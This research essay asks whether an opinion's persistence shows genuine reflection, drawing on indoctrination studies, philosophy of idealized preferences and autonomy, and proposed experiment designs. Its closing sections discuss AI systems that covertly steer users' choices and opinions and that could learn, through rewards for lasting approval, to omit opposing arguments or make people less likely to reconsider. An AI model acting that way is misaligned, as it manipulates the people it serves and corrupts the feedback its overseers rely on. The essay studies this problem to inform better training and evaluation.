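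The same finding suggests that the belief survived partly because other people shared it. A man who learned to hate Jews at school in 1938 might have heard his parents and neighbours agree with him for decades after the Nazi regime and its official teaching ended. In the towns where the 1930s generation was most extreme, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than elsewhere.

### Life in East Germany

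Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln looked at who people thought should provide financial security for families and people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. They adjusted for income, occupation and other personal characteristics, since poorer people have more to gain from state support. The gap between former East and West Germans was much larger in older generations, ranging from 21 to 49 percentage points among people born in 1930 or earlier, compared with 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975.

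Between 1997 and 2002 the overall gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their views, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would close within about 20 to 40 years of reunification if it kept shrinking at the same rate.

When the same survey repeated the questions in 2017, former East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to support people who are sick. On average, individuals' views had not converged any further since 2002. People born after reunification to East German parents also favoured state support more than those with West German parents, wherever they lived. The gap shrank fairly quickly at first and then much more slowly, as the effects of presidential campaign ads do, but over decades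 rather than days.

These preferences are less clearly a result of indoctrination than antisemitism is. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list communist teaching and state-controlled media as possible causes, but also habit and a liking for some of the old policies. A woman who had lived under both systems and lost her job in the 1990s may have had better grounds than most people for judging which gave her more security.

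### China's new textbooks

Cantoni and colleagues had the strongest design for identifying a cause. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high-school politics textbooks to shape students' beliefs, and provinces received them in different years. Students in the same province who started high school one year apart could therefore have entirely different textbooks. The researchers compared these changes across provinces to adjust for lasting differences between provinces and general differences between year groups.

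In 2013, nearly 2,000 students at Peking University answered an online survey. Those who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in other institutions and in people generally was no higher, so the textbooks had not simply made them more trusting. Their views on the environment shifted slightly away from what the government intended, though this could be due to chance.

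To show how persuasive the books were, Cantoni and colleagues estimated what share of the students who would not otherwise have held a view came to hold it because of the new curriculum. If 50% of students would hold a view anyway and the books raise this to 54%, the persuasion rate is:

persuasion rate = (54 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.08

The median rate across their questions was 8%. Most students who would have disagreed with the official view therefore still did.

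The effects were about the same size in year groups that had left school at different times, so they showed little sign of fading over these few years. But the government that commissioned the textbooks was still in power and still influenced what students read and heard. The books also contained new facts, including some about local elections, and students who had used them knew more about these elections. Some students may have changed their opinions because they had learned something relevant, even though the government had selected what they learned.

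### What keeps these beliefs in place

Childhood exposure is one plausible reason that indoctrination lasts, because children have few earlier beliefs to compare with what they hear and depend on the adults who teach them. But early teaching is neither sufficient nor necessary for a belief to last. Most children of Unification Church members left the movement, and the oldest East Germans, who were at least 15 when the war ended, differed most from their Western contemporaries.

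People may also keep a belief because they would lose too much by giving it up. Members of the Unification Church often lived together, worked long hours for the movement and accepted a spouse they had never met. Someone who left could lose her home, job, friends and marriage at once. Fear of these losses might only stop her from leaving, but it also gives her a motive to find reasons for staying, and she hears other believers repeat the doctrine every day.

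Control of information reduces the chance that a person will hear a good objection. The Chinese prisons had almost complete control, since the authorities decided which newspapers prisoners read and whom they spoke to. The textbook results suggest that influence can last without this much control, since Peking University students could find other views online, and many probably did.

Finally, believers can learn from a doctrine how to interpret criticism before they hear it. Members of the Unification Church regarded outsiders as satanic, and Barker found that they might feel obliged to report one another's doubts to their leaders, so a member with doubts had few people she could safely discuss them with. In the Chinese prisons, if a prisoner took slightly too much food or moved out of his sleeping space at night, his cellmates treated it as evidence of bourgeois selfishness, and he could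 do almost nothing that would count as evidence of his innocence.

### Why such beliefs can resist argument

Bayes' theorem shows how a doctrine can protect itself:

odds after an objection = odds before × P(objection | doctrine true) / P(objection | doctrine false)

Suppose a member is 80% sure of her group's teachings, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then hears a convincing objection that she would be four times as likely to hear if the teachings were false as if they were true. Her odds fall to 1 to 1, so she is 50% sure.

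If the group has taught her that evil forces will send clever critics to test her, she expects to hear convincing objections even if the teachings are true. A convincing objection is then equally likely whether the teachings are true or false, so hearing one leaves her 80% sure. If she thinks the objection is 1.5 times as likely when the teachings are true, hearing it raises her odds to 6 to 1, or 86%.

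Her belief would survive both a direct counterargument and the passage of time. This is a problem for the suggestion that resistance to correction might be a better guide to reflection than durability. A person's opinion can withstand an objection because she has considered the objection and found it weak, or because she has learned to treat every objection as an attack.

Barker reports that many people kidnapped by deprogrammers went back to their movement more fanatical than before. We would expect this if the doctrine had taught them to see outsiders as enemies. But being kidnapped is also a good reason to distrust the kidnapper's arguments, so the doctrine may have contributed little.

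This kind of protection is rarely complete. Conspiracy theories often explain contrary evidence as part of a cover-up, yet conversations with an AI that responded to the evidence people gave for their beliefs reduced belief by about a fifth. Most Unification Church converts also left, even though the church had taught them that the outside world was satanic. A doctrine may explain away criticism in general without giving a believer a satisfying answer to the particular fact that bothers her.

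### Does durability count when nobody is coerced?

Of these cases, the survival of Nazi antisemitism most clearly shows that a belief can last for decades without reflection, so durability alone can't show that someone reflected. The cases give less support to the claim that indoctrinated beliefs generally outlast reflective ones. Intense pressure on adults mostly produced behaviour that stopped when the pressure did, or memberships that ended within two years. The longest-lasting effects came from years of ordinary schooling and everyday life, usually with some support from family or neighbours afterwards.

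Someone who still wants to use durability as evidence of genuine reflection can reply that people in persuasion experiments talk to a canvasser or a chatbot for a few minutes and are then free to read and say what they like. If researchers know that nobody coerced or isolated the participants, they can set aside the cases of indoctrination and cult conversion.

In a closed group, unreflective changes of opinion may last as often as reflective ones, and if so, we can't use durability to tell them apart. But if unreflective changes last less often than reflective ones among people who are free to hear other views, a lasting change in such a person is some evidence of reflection.

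But people can keep unreflective changes without any coercion, as those who accepted the altered answers did. People who are free to hear the other side also may not hear it, since readers who could choose their own articles mostly chose one-sided ones. To rule out isolation, researchers would have to check what participants read and whom they talked to.

A researcher would also need to know how the person acquired the belief. By 1996, West Germans born in the 1930s had lived in a democracy for almost half a century, with a free press and no Hitler Youth. A researcher who checked only their recent surroundings would have found no coercion, and could have mistaken beliefs that some of them had learned as children for considered opinions.

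## Is lasting over time the same as surviving further reflection?

A German who was taught at school in 1940 that Jews were a danger to the country, and still believed it in 1996, had kept the belief for 56 years. That doesn't show what he would have thought if he had studied the evidence and asked why his teachers had said so. Persistence describes what happened between two dates, while stability under further reflection depends on whether the person would still hold the opinion with more information, better reasoning and knowledge of where it came from.

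Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. If nobody opened the boxes, Fred could go on asking for box A for twenty years, although one look inside would change his mind. Opinions can also fade even though they would survive reflection, so there are four possibilities:

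| | Would survive further reflection | Would not survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted | A woman reads the evidence on seat belts, starts wearing one and still thinks it wise ten years later | A man grows up believing that left-handed people are untrustworthy and never examines the belief |
| Faded | A patient compares two treatments carefully and prefers the newer one, but a year later she has forgotten why and drifts back to the older one | A shopper leaves a sales talk convinced that he needs a bread machine and loses interest by the weekend |

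A follow-up survey can show whether an opinion has lasted, but not whether it would survive further reflection, which is what anyone who wants to know people's considered opinions needs to find out.

An opinion can be stable under reflection even if the person has never reflected on it. A child who accepts on trust that the earth orbits the sun hasn't weighed the reasons for it, but she would still believe it after studying astronomy.

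### What people would want after reflecting

Idealized preferences are what a person would want after reflecting under better conditions than their actual ones. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are, but in the best-known accounts, how long someone has held a preference makes no difference.

John Rawls made one of these accounts famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method, also called reflective equilibrium, as working back and forth among one's considered judgments. A man might believe that he must never break a promise, but also that he should miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. He has to revise one of these beliefs, and he keeps revising until his principles and his judgments about particular cases fit together.

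*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person only organises the moral judgments she already has, from wide, in which she also considers rival moral views and the arguments for them. A lifelong antisemite could reach a narrow equilibrium without meeting an objection, so only the wide version would test his belief.

In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind and reasons about them without mistakes. Someone who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the aversion after reminding himself vividly and often enough how rarely dogs bite.

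Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, explains why the informed self has to act as an adviser. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time, so she has no wish to look it up, but she would advise her actual self to.

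Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to humanity and proposes it as a goal for a very powerful AI. Our "coherent extrapolated volition" is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. But Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred subsided. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

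All these accounts must explain why corrected preferences should matter more than actual ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses an objection by David Enoch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if a person's preferences determine what is good for her, it is unclear what correcting them could achieve.

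Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone trying to find out which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between flavours, even though only her own taste can settle the question. The reply is persuasive for cases like Fred's, where the person has a clear aim but is wrong about a fact. It is less helpful when someone has the facts right but wants two incompatible things.

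### Is there a single idealized standpoint?

Sobel's (1994) *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that accounts based on full information are unworkable. A person has to live some lives to judge them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another as someone without that history would. A woman who has run a nightclub for thirty years can't then find out what a convent is like for someone who has never known anything else.

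We could imagine an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel answers that recalling all these lives at once would be very different from living any of them, so she might still misjudge them. He also points out that a fully informed person's views would change over time. We would then have many advisers, some of whom disagree, and no obvious reason to listen to one over another.

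Connie Rosati raised two related problems in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that people may not care what their adviser wants. A tactless woman's adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how her remarks affect them, but if the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. The second problem concerns the choice between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would need such a changeable personality that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

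Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Rosati's arguments also apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options, so they don't rule out an adviser who knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motives. The tactless woman may lack empathy but wish she were kinder, which would give her a reason to listen.

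Another reply is to require less of the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, notes that much of Sobel's argument depends on requiring the adviser to never make a mistake. An adviser could be reliable about most choices but unable to rank a few very different lives.

crazy88 and the post's co-author consider replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Several versions of the person, each of whom has developed differently, would vote and bargain over what to recommend. This provides a way to settle disagreements without anyone having to live a hundred lives and forget them. But none of the members would know every life from the inside, and the result could depend on who gets a seat.

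The modest replies answer most of these objections for someone studying public opinion. Nobody has to live every possible life to discover that Fred would prefer box B. But if the adviser doesn't know everything, someone must decide what she learns, and the result may depend on that decision.

### Different ways of reflecting

People with the same information may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. A woman undecided about assisted dying might work in a hospice for a month and then read the philosophical arguments, or do the reverse. If she starts at the hospice, she may read about the right to choose with a particular patient in mind. If she starts with the books, she may arrive at the hospice looking for signs that families pressure the dying. She could end up supporting assisted dying in one case and opposing it in the other.

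Asking which order she would choose on reflection doesn't help, because that answer could also depend on how she reflects. Once she reaches a conclusion, she is likely to approve of the process that led her to it.

Yudkowsky accepts that further reflection could lead the same person to different conclusions. In his example, teaching Fred enough to design an AI would take years, and different possible versions of Fred would probably design different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and thinks an AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. He would also give less weight to wishes that the person would find hard to understand today, but would discount warnings much less than positive instructions.

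We can also keep the idea of a considered opinion even if methods of reflection disagree. If almost every reasonable way of reflecting would lead someone to abandon a view, as with Fred's preference for box A, we can say that the view doesn't survive reflection. If the methods disagree, as they might about assisted dying, the person may not yet have a considered opinion.

### A model of reflection with two resting points

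Reflection could also preserve an indoctrinated belief. In a simple model, 0 means that a person is undecided about a doctrine, positive numbers mean that she accepts it and negative numbers that she rejects it. Each time she reflects, she finds the arguments on her own side a little more convincing, so her view gets stronger. The gain shrinks as her view approaches full strength, at 1 or −1:

new view = old view + ½ × old view × (1 − old view²)

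Two people who start close together then move to opposite extremes:

| Starting view | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

At 1 and −1, the formula returns the number it started with, so more reflection changes nothing. The starting view alone determines which of the two a person reaches. If one child got a view of 0.2 from school and another got −0.2, both could reflect for the rest of their lives and end up with opposite opinions that no further reflection would change.

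A single objection may make no lasting difference. If it moves a believer from 1 to 0.5, she climbs back to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98 over the next three rounds of reflection.

A steady supply of evidence has more effect. If evidence against the doctrine lowers everyone's view by 0.1 in each round, the resting points move to about 0.88 and −1.09, but anyone who starts above about 0.21 still ends up a believer. If it lowers everyone's view by 0.25 in each round, the upper resting point disappears and everyone eventually rejects the doctrine. A group can keep its members believing by teaching them to expect clever critics, which reduces the effect of the evidence.

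The model assumes that people favour arguments for what they already think. If they judged each argument impartially, there might be only one resting point. The model therefore shows that an indoctrinated belief can be stable under reflection, but not how often this happens. Brandt accepted a similar consequence of his own account, which counted a desire as rational if no amount of exposure to the facts would remove it.

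### Learning where an opinion came from

The model leaves out what happens when people learn how they acquired their starting view. Someone who discovers that a dictatorship designed her school lessons has a new reason to doubt what she learned there.

Philosophers of autonomy (roughly, governing oneself) disagree about whether a person's history matters. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, how they came to have it makes no difference to their responsibility. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects that a person's approval of her own desires may itself come from indoctrination.

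John Christman's account of autonomy includes conditions about the past. In the 1991 version quoted by Mele (1993) in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not inhibited by anything.

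*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes Christman's later version, from 2009, which concerns how a person would respond now if she thought critically about how one of her basic values arose. She must not feel alienated from the value, where alienation means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Again, nothing may distort her reflection.

Christman wrote the 2009 version for basic values, but it also gives plausible results for smaller opinions. The Swedish student came to support state control of schools because a tablet altered her answer. If she learned of the switch, she might be embarrassed and drop the opinion, which would mean it was not really hers. A farmer's daughter who values thrift might realise that she would have cared less about it if she had grown up rich, but she would probably still be glad that her parents taught it to her.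 Christman's approach has the advantage of counting her value as her own. Nobody chooses their upbringing, so a test that rejected every value with an unchosen cause would leave people with no values of their own.

The man who went to school in 1940 is a harder case. He might learn exactly how the Nazis designed his lessons and reply that they happened to be right about the Jews. He feels no alienation, so his belief seems to pass the test. Christman could answer that the man's schooling still distorts his reflection. But the farmer's daughter also judges thrift by standards her parents gave her, so we need a way to distinguish distortion from ordinary influence.

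The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing undermines autonomy, but calls the general distinction "extremely elusive". One plausible difference is that the daughter's parents let her meet spendthrifts and argue with them, while the boy's teachers punished doubt and hid the opposing evidence. But many real upbringings fall in between. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, says it is unclear whether typical victims of oppression face conditions that prevent reflection altogether.

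Quante raises a different problem with Christman's test. If only deep alienation counts against a value, the test is too easy to pass, because people can be seriously uneasy about a value without repudiating it. If any unease counts, the test is too strict, because most people have mixed feelings about some things they care about.

Mele's own condition is about what happened to a person, whatever they think of it. In his 2025 article he imagines a woman who has become exceptionally kind through hard work. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele argues that she is not responsible for what she does. Being delighted to learn how she got her new values would not make her responsible.

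The condition applies to a sudden and radical change in someone who was responsible for their earlier values, so it doesn't cover the schoolboy, who was too young to have formed such values. It also doesn't imply that the boy was responsible for his antisemitism, because Mele describes only one way people can lack responsibility. Mele is also writing about blame and praise, not about whose opinions to count as considered.

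The way a person holds an opinion can also change after she acquires it. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy depends on how people continue to hold their attitudes as well as how they developed them. A man might adopt his father's religion without thinking, examine it seriously at forty and decide to keep it. His brother might keep the same religion because the thought of leaving terrifies him. Both beliefs have the same origin and have lasted equally long, but the first man has a much stronger claim to call his belief his own.

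### When the change alters the judge

Learning about the past is less useful if the change has also altered how a person judges that past. The kind woman's new values lead her to approve of the manipulation that produced them. If we ask her a year later whether she is glad it happened, her approval mainly shows that the manipulation worked.

Ordinary life can have similar effects. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative because people can't know in advance what they are like and because they change what people care about. Her best-known example is having a child. A woman who values her freedom may decide against it, but if she had become a mother, she might have come to care most about her child and been glad of her choice. Her satisfaction would be sincere, but it would not prove that she had been wrong to value her freedom. She may be equally satisfied if she remains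 childless.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster wrote about preferences that adapt to what people can have. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences as ones people unconsciously adjust to oppressive conditions. A woman whose family would never let her study might lose interest in university and say at fifty that she never wanted to go. Her preference may have lasted thirty years because her family kept her from studying all that time.

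Dismissing every such preference would be hasty. Feminist philosophers disagree about when these cases involve a loss of autonomy. After an injury, someone may deliberately adjust her hopes and find activities she values as much as the ones she lost. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* describes the underlying difficulty: anyone who thinks a person's own attitudes determine her well-being still has to separate the flawed attitudes from the sound ones, while still treating her point of view as authoritative.

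Later approval is weak evidence of a good change if people would approve of bad changes nearly as often. Suppose that 100 people change for the better and 100 for the worse, and that 95 of the first group and 90 of the second later approve of the change. Of the 185 who approve, 51% changed for the better, compared with 50% of all 200. This is a problem for reflective endorsement in *Constructive Alignment*, which means judging a course of change from the person's later standpoint.

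Giving the earlier self a veto would not solve the problem. A callous teenager might object to becoming more sympathetic, but we wouldn't conclude that he should stay as he is. If the earlier and later selves both approve of a change when they understand how it would happen, that is better evidence than approval from only one of them. When they disagree, there may be no neutral judge. Rosati's doubts about an adviser who could appreciate both sympathy and insensitivity apply here too.

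### What persistence can still contribute

Persistence is useful evidence when people had a chance to reflect between the two surveys. A man who supports a new bus lane and still supports it after a year of using the road, hearing shopkeepers complain and seeing the accident figures has gone through part of what Rawls or Brandt would require. If he had spent the year abroad and heard nothing about the lane, the same answer would be much weaker evidence.

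A second survey can also help identify passing moods and careless answers. If someone supports the bus lane on Monday and opposes it on Thursday without learning anything new, neither answer is a good guide to what she would think after reflecting.

Persistence is irrelevant when the person can look at the reasons again. The doctor whose patient forgot why she preferred the newer treatment can give her the evidence again to learn what she would choose on reflection. Her answer after an hour with it would be more informative than another year of waiting.

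## How could a study tell reflective change from influence?

A follow-up survey after two months shows only whether an opinion has lasted. Researchers can learn more by also testing the opinion, for example by arguing against it or telling people how they came to hold it. Each test is ambiguous on its own, but together they can distinguish changes that look identical in the survey alone.

### Arguing against the new opinion

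At the follow-up, researchers can present a strong counterargument and measure how much of the opinion change remains. Either result is ambiguous, because people can keep their opinion without weighing the objection, as some believers in closed groups do, and a thoughtful person should change her mind when she hears a good objection.

A study could give a random half of participants a strong objection and the other half a weak one. For example, if support for a new tram line falls by 8 points after the strong objection and by 1 point after the weak one, people are probably judging the objections on their merits. If support falls by 4 points after either, they may simply be reacting to disagreement.

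Kalla and Broockman tried a simpler version by showing people an opposing ad during their follow-up surveys. The effects of the canvassing survived, but one ad can't show whether viewers had weighed its arguments.

### Telling people how they were influenced

Researchers can test whether people endorse a change by explaining the influence to them and asking for a fresh judgment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 people who chose an e-book using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. When the chatbot actively promoted these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using the search page.

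Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, and roughly a third kept the book. They chose again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by 1.2 points in the search group.

Most people who had kept their book therefore still wanted it. But the 5-point fall is an average that includes people who chose unpromoted books, so it may understate the reaction of those the chatbot steered. The second choice was also between the book and a dollar, so a reader who wished she had picked a history book might still have kept her thriller. Only a new choice from the whole catalogue would reveal this.

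An opinion can also survive disclosure because people don't believe the influence affected them. In two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people wrote short essays while an AI suggested text favouring one side, and their opinions moved towards that side. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, explaining the bias straight after the essay did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people beforehand hadn't worked either.

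Most participants denied that the suggestions had influenced them. But in the first experiment, the suggestions changed opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so some of the shift probably came from the experience of writing with the AI, which is not a reason for holding an opinion. If the same was true in the second experiment, disclosure did not eliminate unreflective influence.

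Both research teams asked for the new judgment in the same session, so their results don't show how disclosure would affect an opinion that someone has held for months. The correction that reversed AI-promoted conspiracy beliefs was also immediate, and it combined disclosure with a rebuttal, so we can't tell which of them worked.

### Asking for reasons and allowing more thought

Researchers can ask people at the follow-up why they hold their opinion. Relevant reasons and a fair account of the other side would be evidence of reflection. But people can invent good reasons afterwards, as those who defended altered answers did, and educated people may write better explanations whether or not they reflected.

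Checking whether the reasons are true is not enough, because carefully selected facts can mislead. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average.

A better test is whether the opinion depends on the reasons the person gives for it. If a woman says she supports the tram line because it will reduce traffic, researchers can show her good evidence that it won't. If her support doesn't change at all, traffic was probably not her main reason, although she may have others she didn't mention. Sheen measured how well people recalled the arguments they had heard, which doesn't show whether their opinions depended on those arguments.

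A study could add a second period of reflection to test whether an opinion survives new information. Some participants, chosen at random, would spend an hour with balanced material they hadn't seen before, while the others read about something else. An opinion that stays the same may be well founded, or people may have read selectively or learned nothing important. Deliberative polls give people this kind of time and information, but usually to form opinions rather than to test ones that an earlier persuader produced.

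### Persuading people in opposite directions

Randomly assigning people to hear opposite sides makes these tests easier to interpret. The two groups start out alike, so a later gap between their opinions comes from which side they heard. If both groups then consider the same arguments impartially, the gap should close whichever side is right, so researchers can look for reflection without first deciding what people ought to believe.

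Lyu and colleagues used two-way assignment in their experiment with moral chatbots, and Druckman and colleagues combined it with a later opposing argument. The following design adds disclosure and a longer delay.

Suppose 2,400 adults rate a proposed charge for driving into their city centre from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). An AI argues for the charge with a random half and against it with the other half, and everyone rates it again. Two months later, 900 people from each group return.

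Half of the returning participants in each group, again chosen at random, first rate the charge as before. They then learn that the AI was instructed to persuade them, that its side was chosen at random, and that other people heard the opposite case. They rate the charge again, read the strongest case for each side, and give a final rating. The order of the two cases is random so that neither side benefits from coming second. Everyone else reads about an unrelated topic and answers the same questions, which shows whether repeated questioning alone changes the ratings.

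The people who go through all the steps might give these average ratings:

| | AI argued for | AI argued against | Gap | Share of first gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Straight after | 62 | 42 | 20 | 100% |
| Two months later | 58 | 46 | 12 | 60% |
| After disclosure | 57 | 47 | 10 | 50% |
| After reading both cases | 54 | 51 | 3 | 15% |

Suppose the gap is still 12 points among people who read about an unrelated topic, but 3 points among those who were told about the persuasion and read both cases. An ordinary follow-up would report a retention ratio of 0.6, which is high for a single conversation, even though 9 of the 12 remaining points would disappear with that information.

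People may still have judged the arguments sensibly, first the ones they knew and then the new ones. That would explain why most of the lasting gap remained after disclosure and then closed when they read the other side. But their opinions after two months were a poor guide to their considered views, because those opinions depended heavily on which side they had been randomly given.

With 450 people per group, the margin of error on each gap would be about 2.3 points if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 18 after adjustment for the baseline. The final gap could then be from about 1 to 5 points.

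Other results could start from the same 12-point gap:

| Gap after two months | After disclosure | After both cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 3 | People relied on the arguments they knew, then weighed the new ones |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | People had trusted the AI and stopped when they learned its purpose |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | People had become attached to the side they heard first |

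None of these explanations is certain. In the first case, people might choose moderate ratings to seem fair. In the second, they might be annoyed at the manipulation and reject even the good arguments they heard. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall in their experiment as a reaction of this kind. In the third, people might have skimmed the reading. A short quiz would reveal who had skimmed, and a later survey under another organisation's name would reduce the wish to seem fair.

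Like a retention ratio, the final gap describes a group, so it can't identify which individuals reflected.

### Delayed feedback in AI training

Developers who train AI on human ratings could use similar tests, but most research has instead changed when or how people give feedback. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice, the second time when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel.

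Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downwards. Participants said they had revised their opinions after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere. One had confidently repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the employer had repealed the policy.

The study was too small to show how often this happens, and it had no comparison group of people who gave a second rating without a related event. The surveys may also have changed people's judgments. One participant said the repeated questions made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

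*RLHS* avoids the wait by showing people a simulated outcome. In its human experiment, 200 people shopped for products with set requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution, then learned whether their purchase met the requirements. Among those advised by a model trained on immediate feedback, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after they found out, and 64% regretted their decision. Among those advised by a model trained on *RLHS* feedback, average satisfaction went from 3.69 to 3.71, and 23% regretted their decision.

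This method corrects false expectations, but it works less well if the AI changes what people want, because *RLHS* treats each person's preferences as fixed. A chatbot that persuaded a customer to stop caring about resolution could still get a good rating after she saw the outcome.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people to judge whether someone else's change in values was an improvement. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what mattered to them in situations such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser.

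They count a new value as wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what mattered about it or by balancing it with other concerns. For example, participants agreed that helping someone express her own understanding was wiser than giving her a list of viewpoints.

Using outside judges avoids asking someone to assess a change that has altered her own standards. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. Researchers could test for this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the reverse change. If judges approve of both changes, they are probably responding to the writing.

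### The cost of waiting

Delayed feedback is expensive. If each rating costs $2 and 60% of raters return to give a second one, recruiting 100 people costs $320 and provides 60 pairs of immediate and delayed ratings, or $5.33 per pair. A budget of $10,000 would buy 5,000 immediate ratings but only 1,875 pairs. The people who return may also differ from those who don't.

Bringing raters back is feasible. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) mentions researchers who re-recruited participants from an earlier feedback project, PRISM, to evaluate personalised models. But after two months, developers may have replaced the model that gave the original answers, and advice about hotel prices may be out of date. A low rating could reflect a change in the world rather than a mistake in the advice. Developers could limit these problems by collecting delayed ratings for only a small random sample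 and using them to check whether immediate ratings are misleading.

### Rewarding approval that lasts

If developers reward an AI for approval that lasts, it can earn the reward by giving good advice or by making people less likely to reconsider. It might learn to leave out opposing arguments, encourage people to commit publicly, or warn them that critics are dishonest. It could learn this without intending to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

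*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. A reward function scores each thing an AI does. Most training methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same, but the paper's model allows it to change, partly through the AI's influence.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially scores this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the AI maximises the total of Bob's scores at the time, three showings give:

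−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

From the third showing onwards, converting Bob is worthwhile. If the AI instead maximises the score that Bob gives at the end, even one showing is worthwhile, because Bob has already changed by the time he judges it. Carroll and colleagues say that this objective gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, and they consider standard RLHF similar to it.

Using only Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers collect his ratings, the AI will try to keep him one. Asking him again later may not help, since he may keep requesting the same material. An AI with a longer time horizon may learn that clickbait eventually loses a user's trust, but it also has more time to benefit from changing what the user wants.

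Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. One allows influence only if every version of the person the AI could produce would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. Under that rule, the AI could not act at all in Bob's case.

These examples are theoretical, but data from real conversations suggest that approval can be high when people haven't noticed an influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users gave positive ratings more often than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending an AI-written message that didn't feel like theirs, and in those cases they often expressed regret.

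The ratings came from people who chose to give them, so they may not represent users in general. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict how people would rate an answer. They found that using it to choose answers didn't reduce such influence or substantially increase it. A bias in users' ratings therefore doesn't always carry over fully into training.

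Developers could reward the judgments people give after disclosure and after hearing the opposing case. This would reward one-sided persuasion less, although an AI could still benefit from teaching people to dismiss the other side in advance. It may be safer to keep these judgments out of training and use them only to test finished models. But if developers repeatedly discard models that do badly on the test, they may still end up with one that is good at entrenching opinions.
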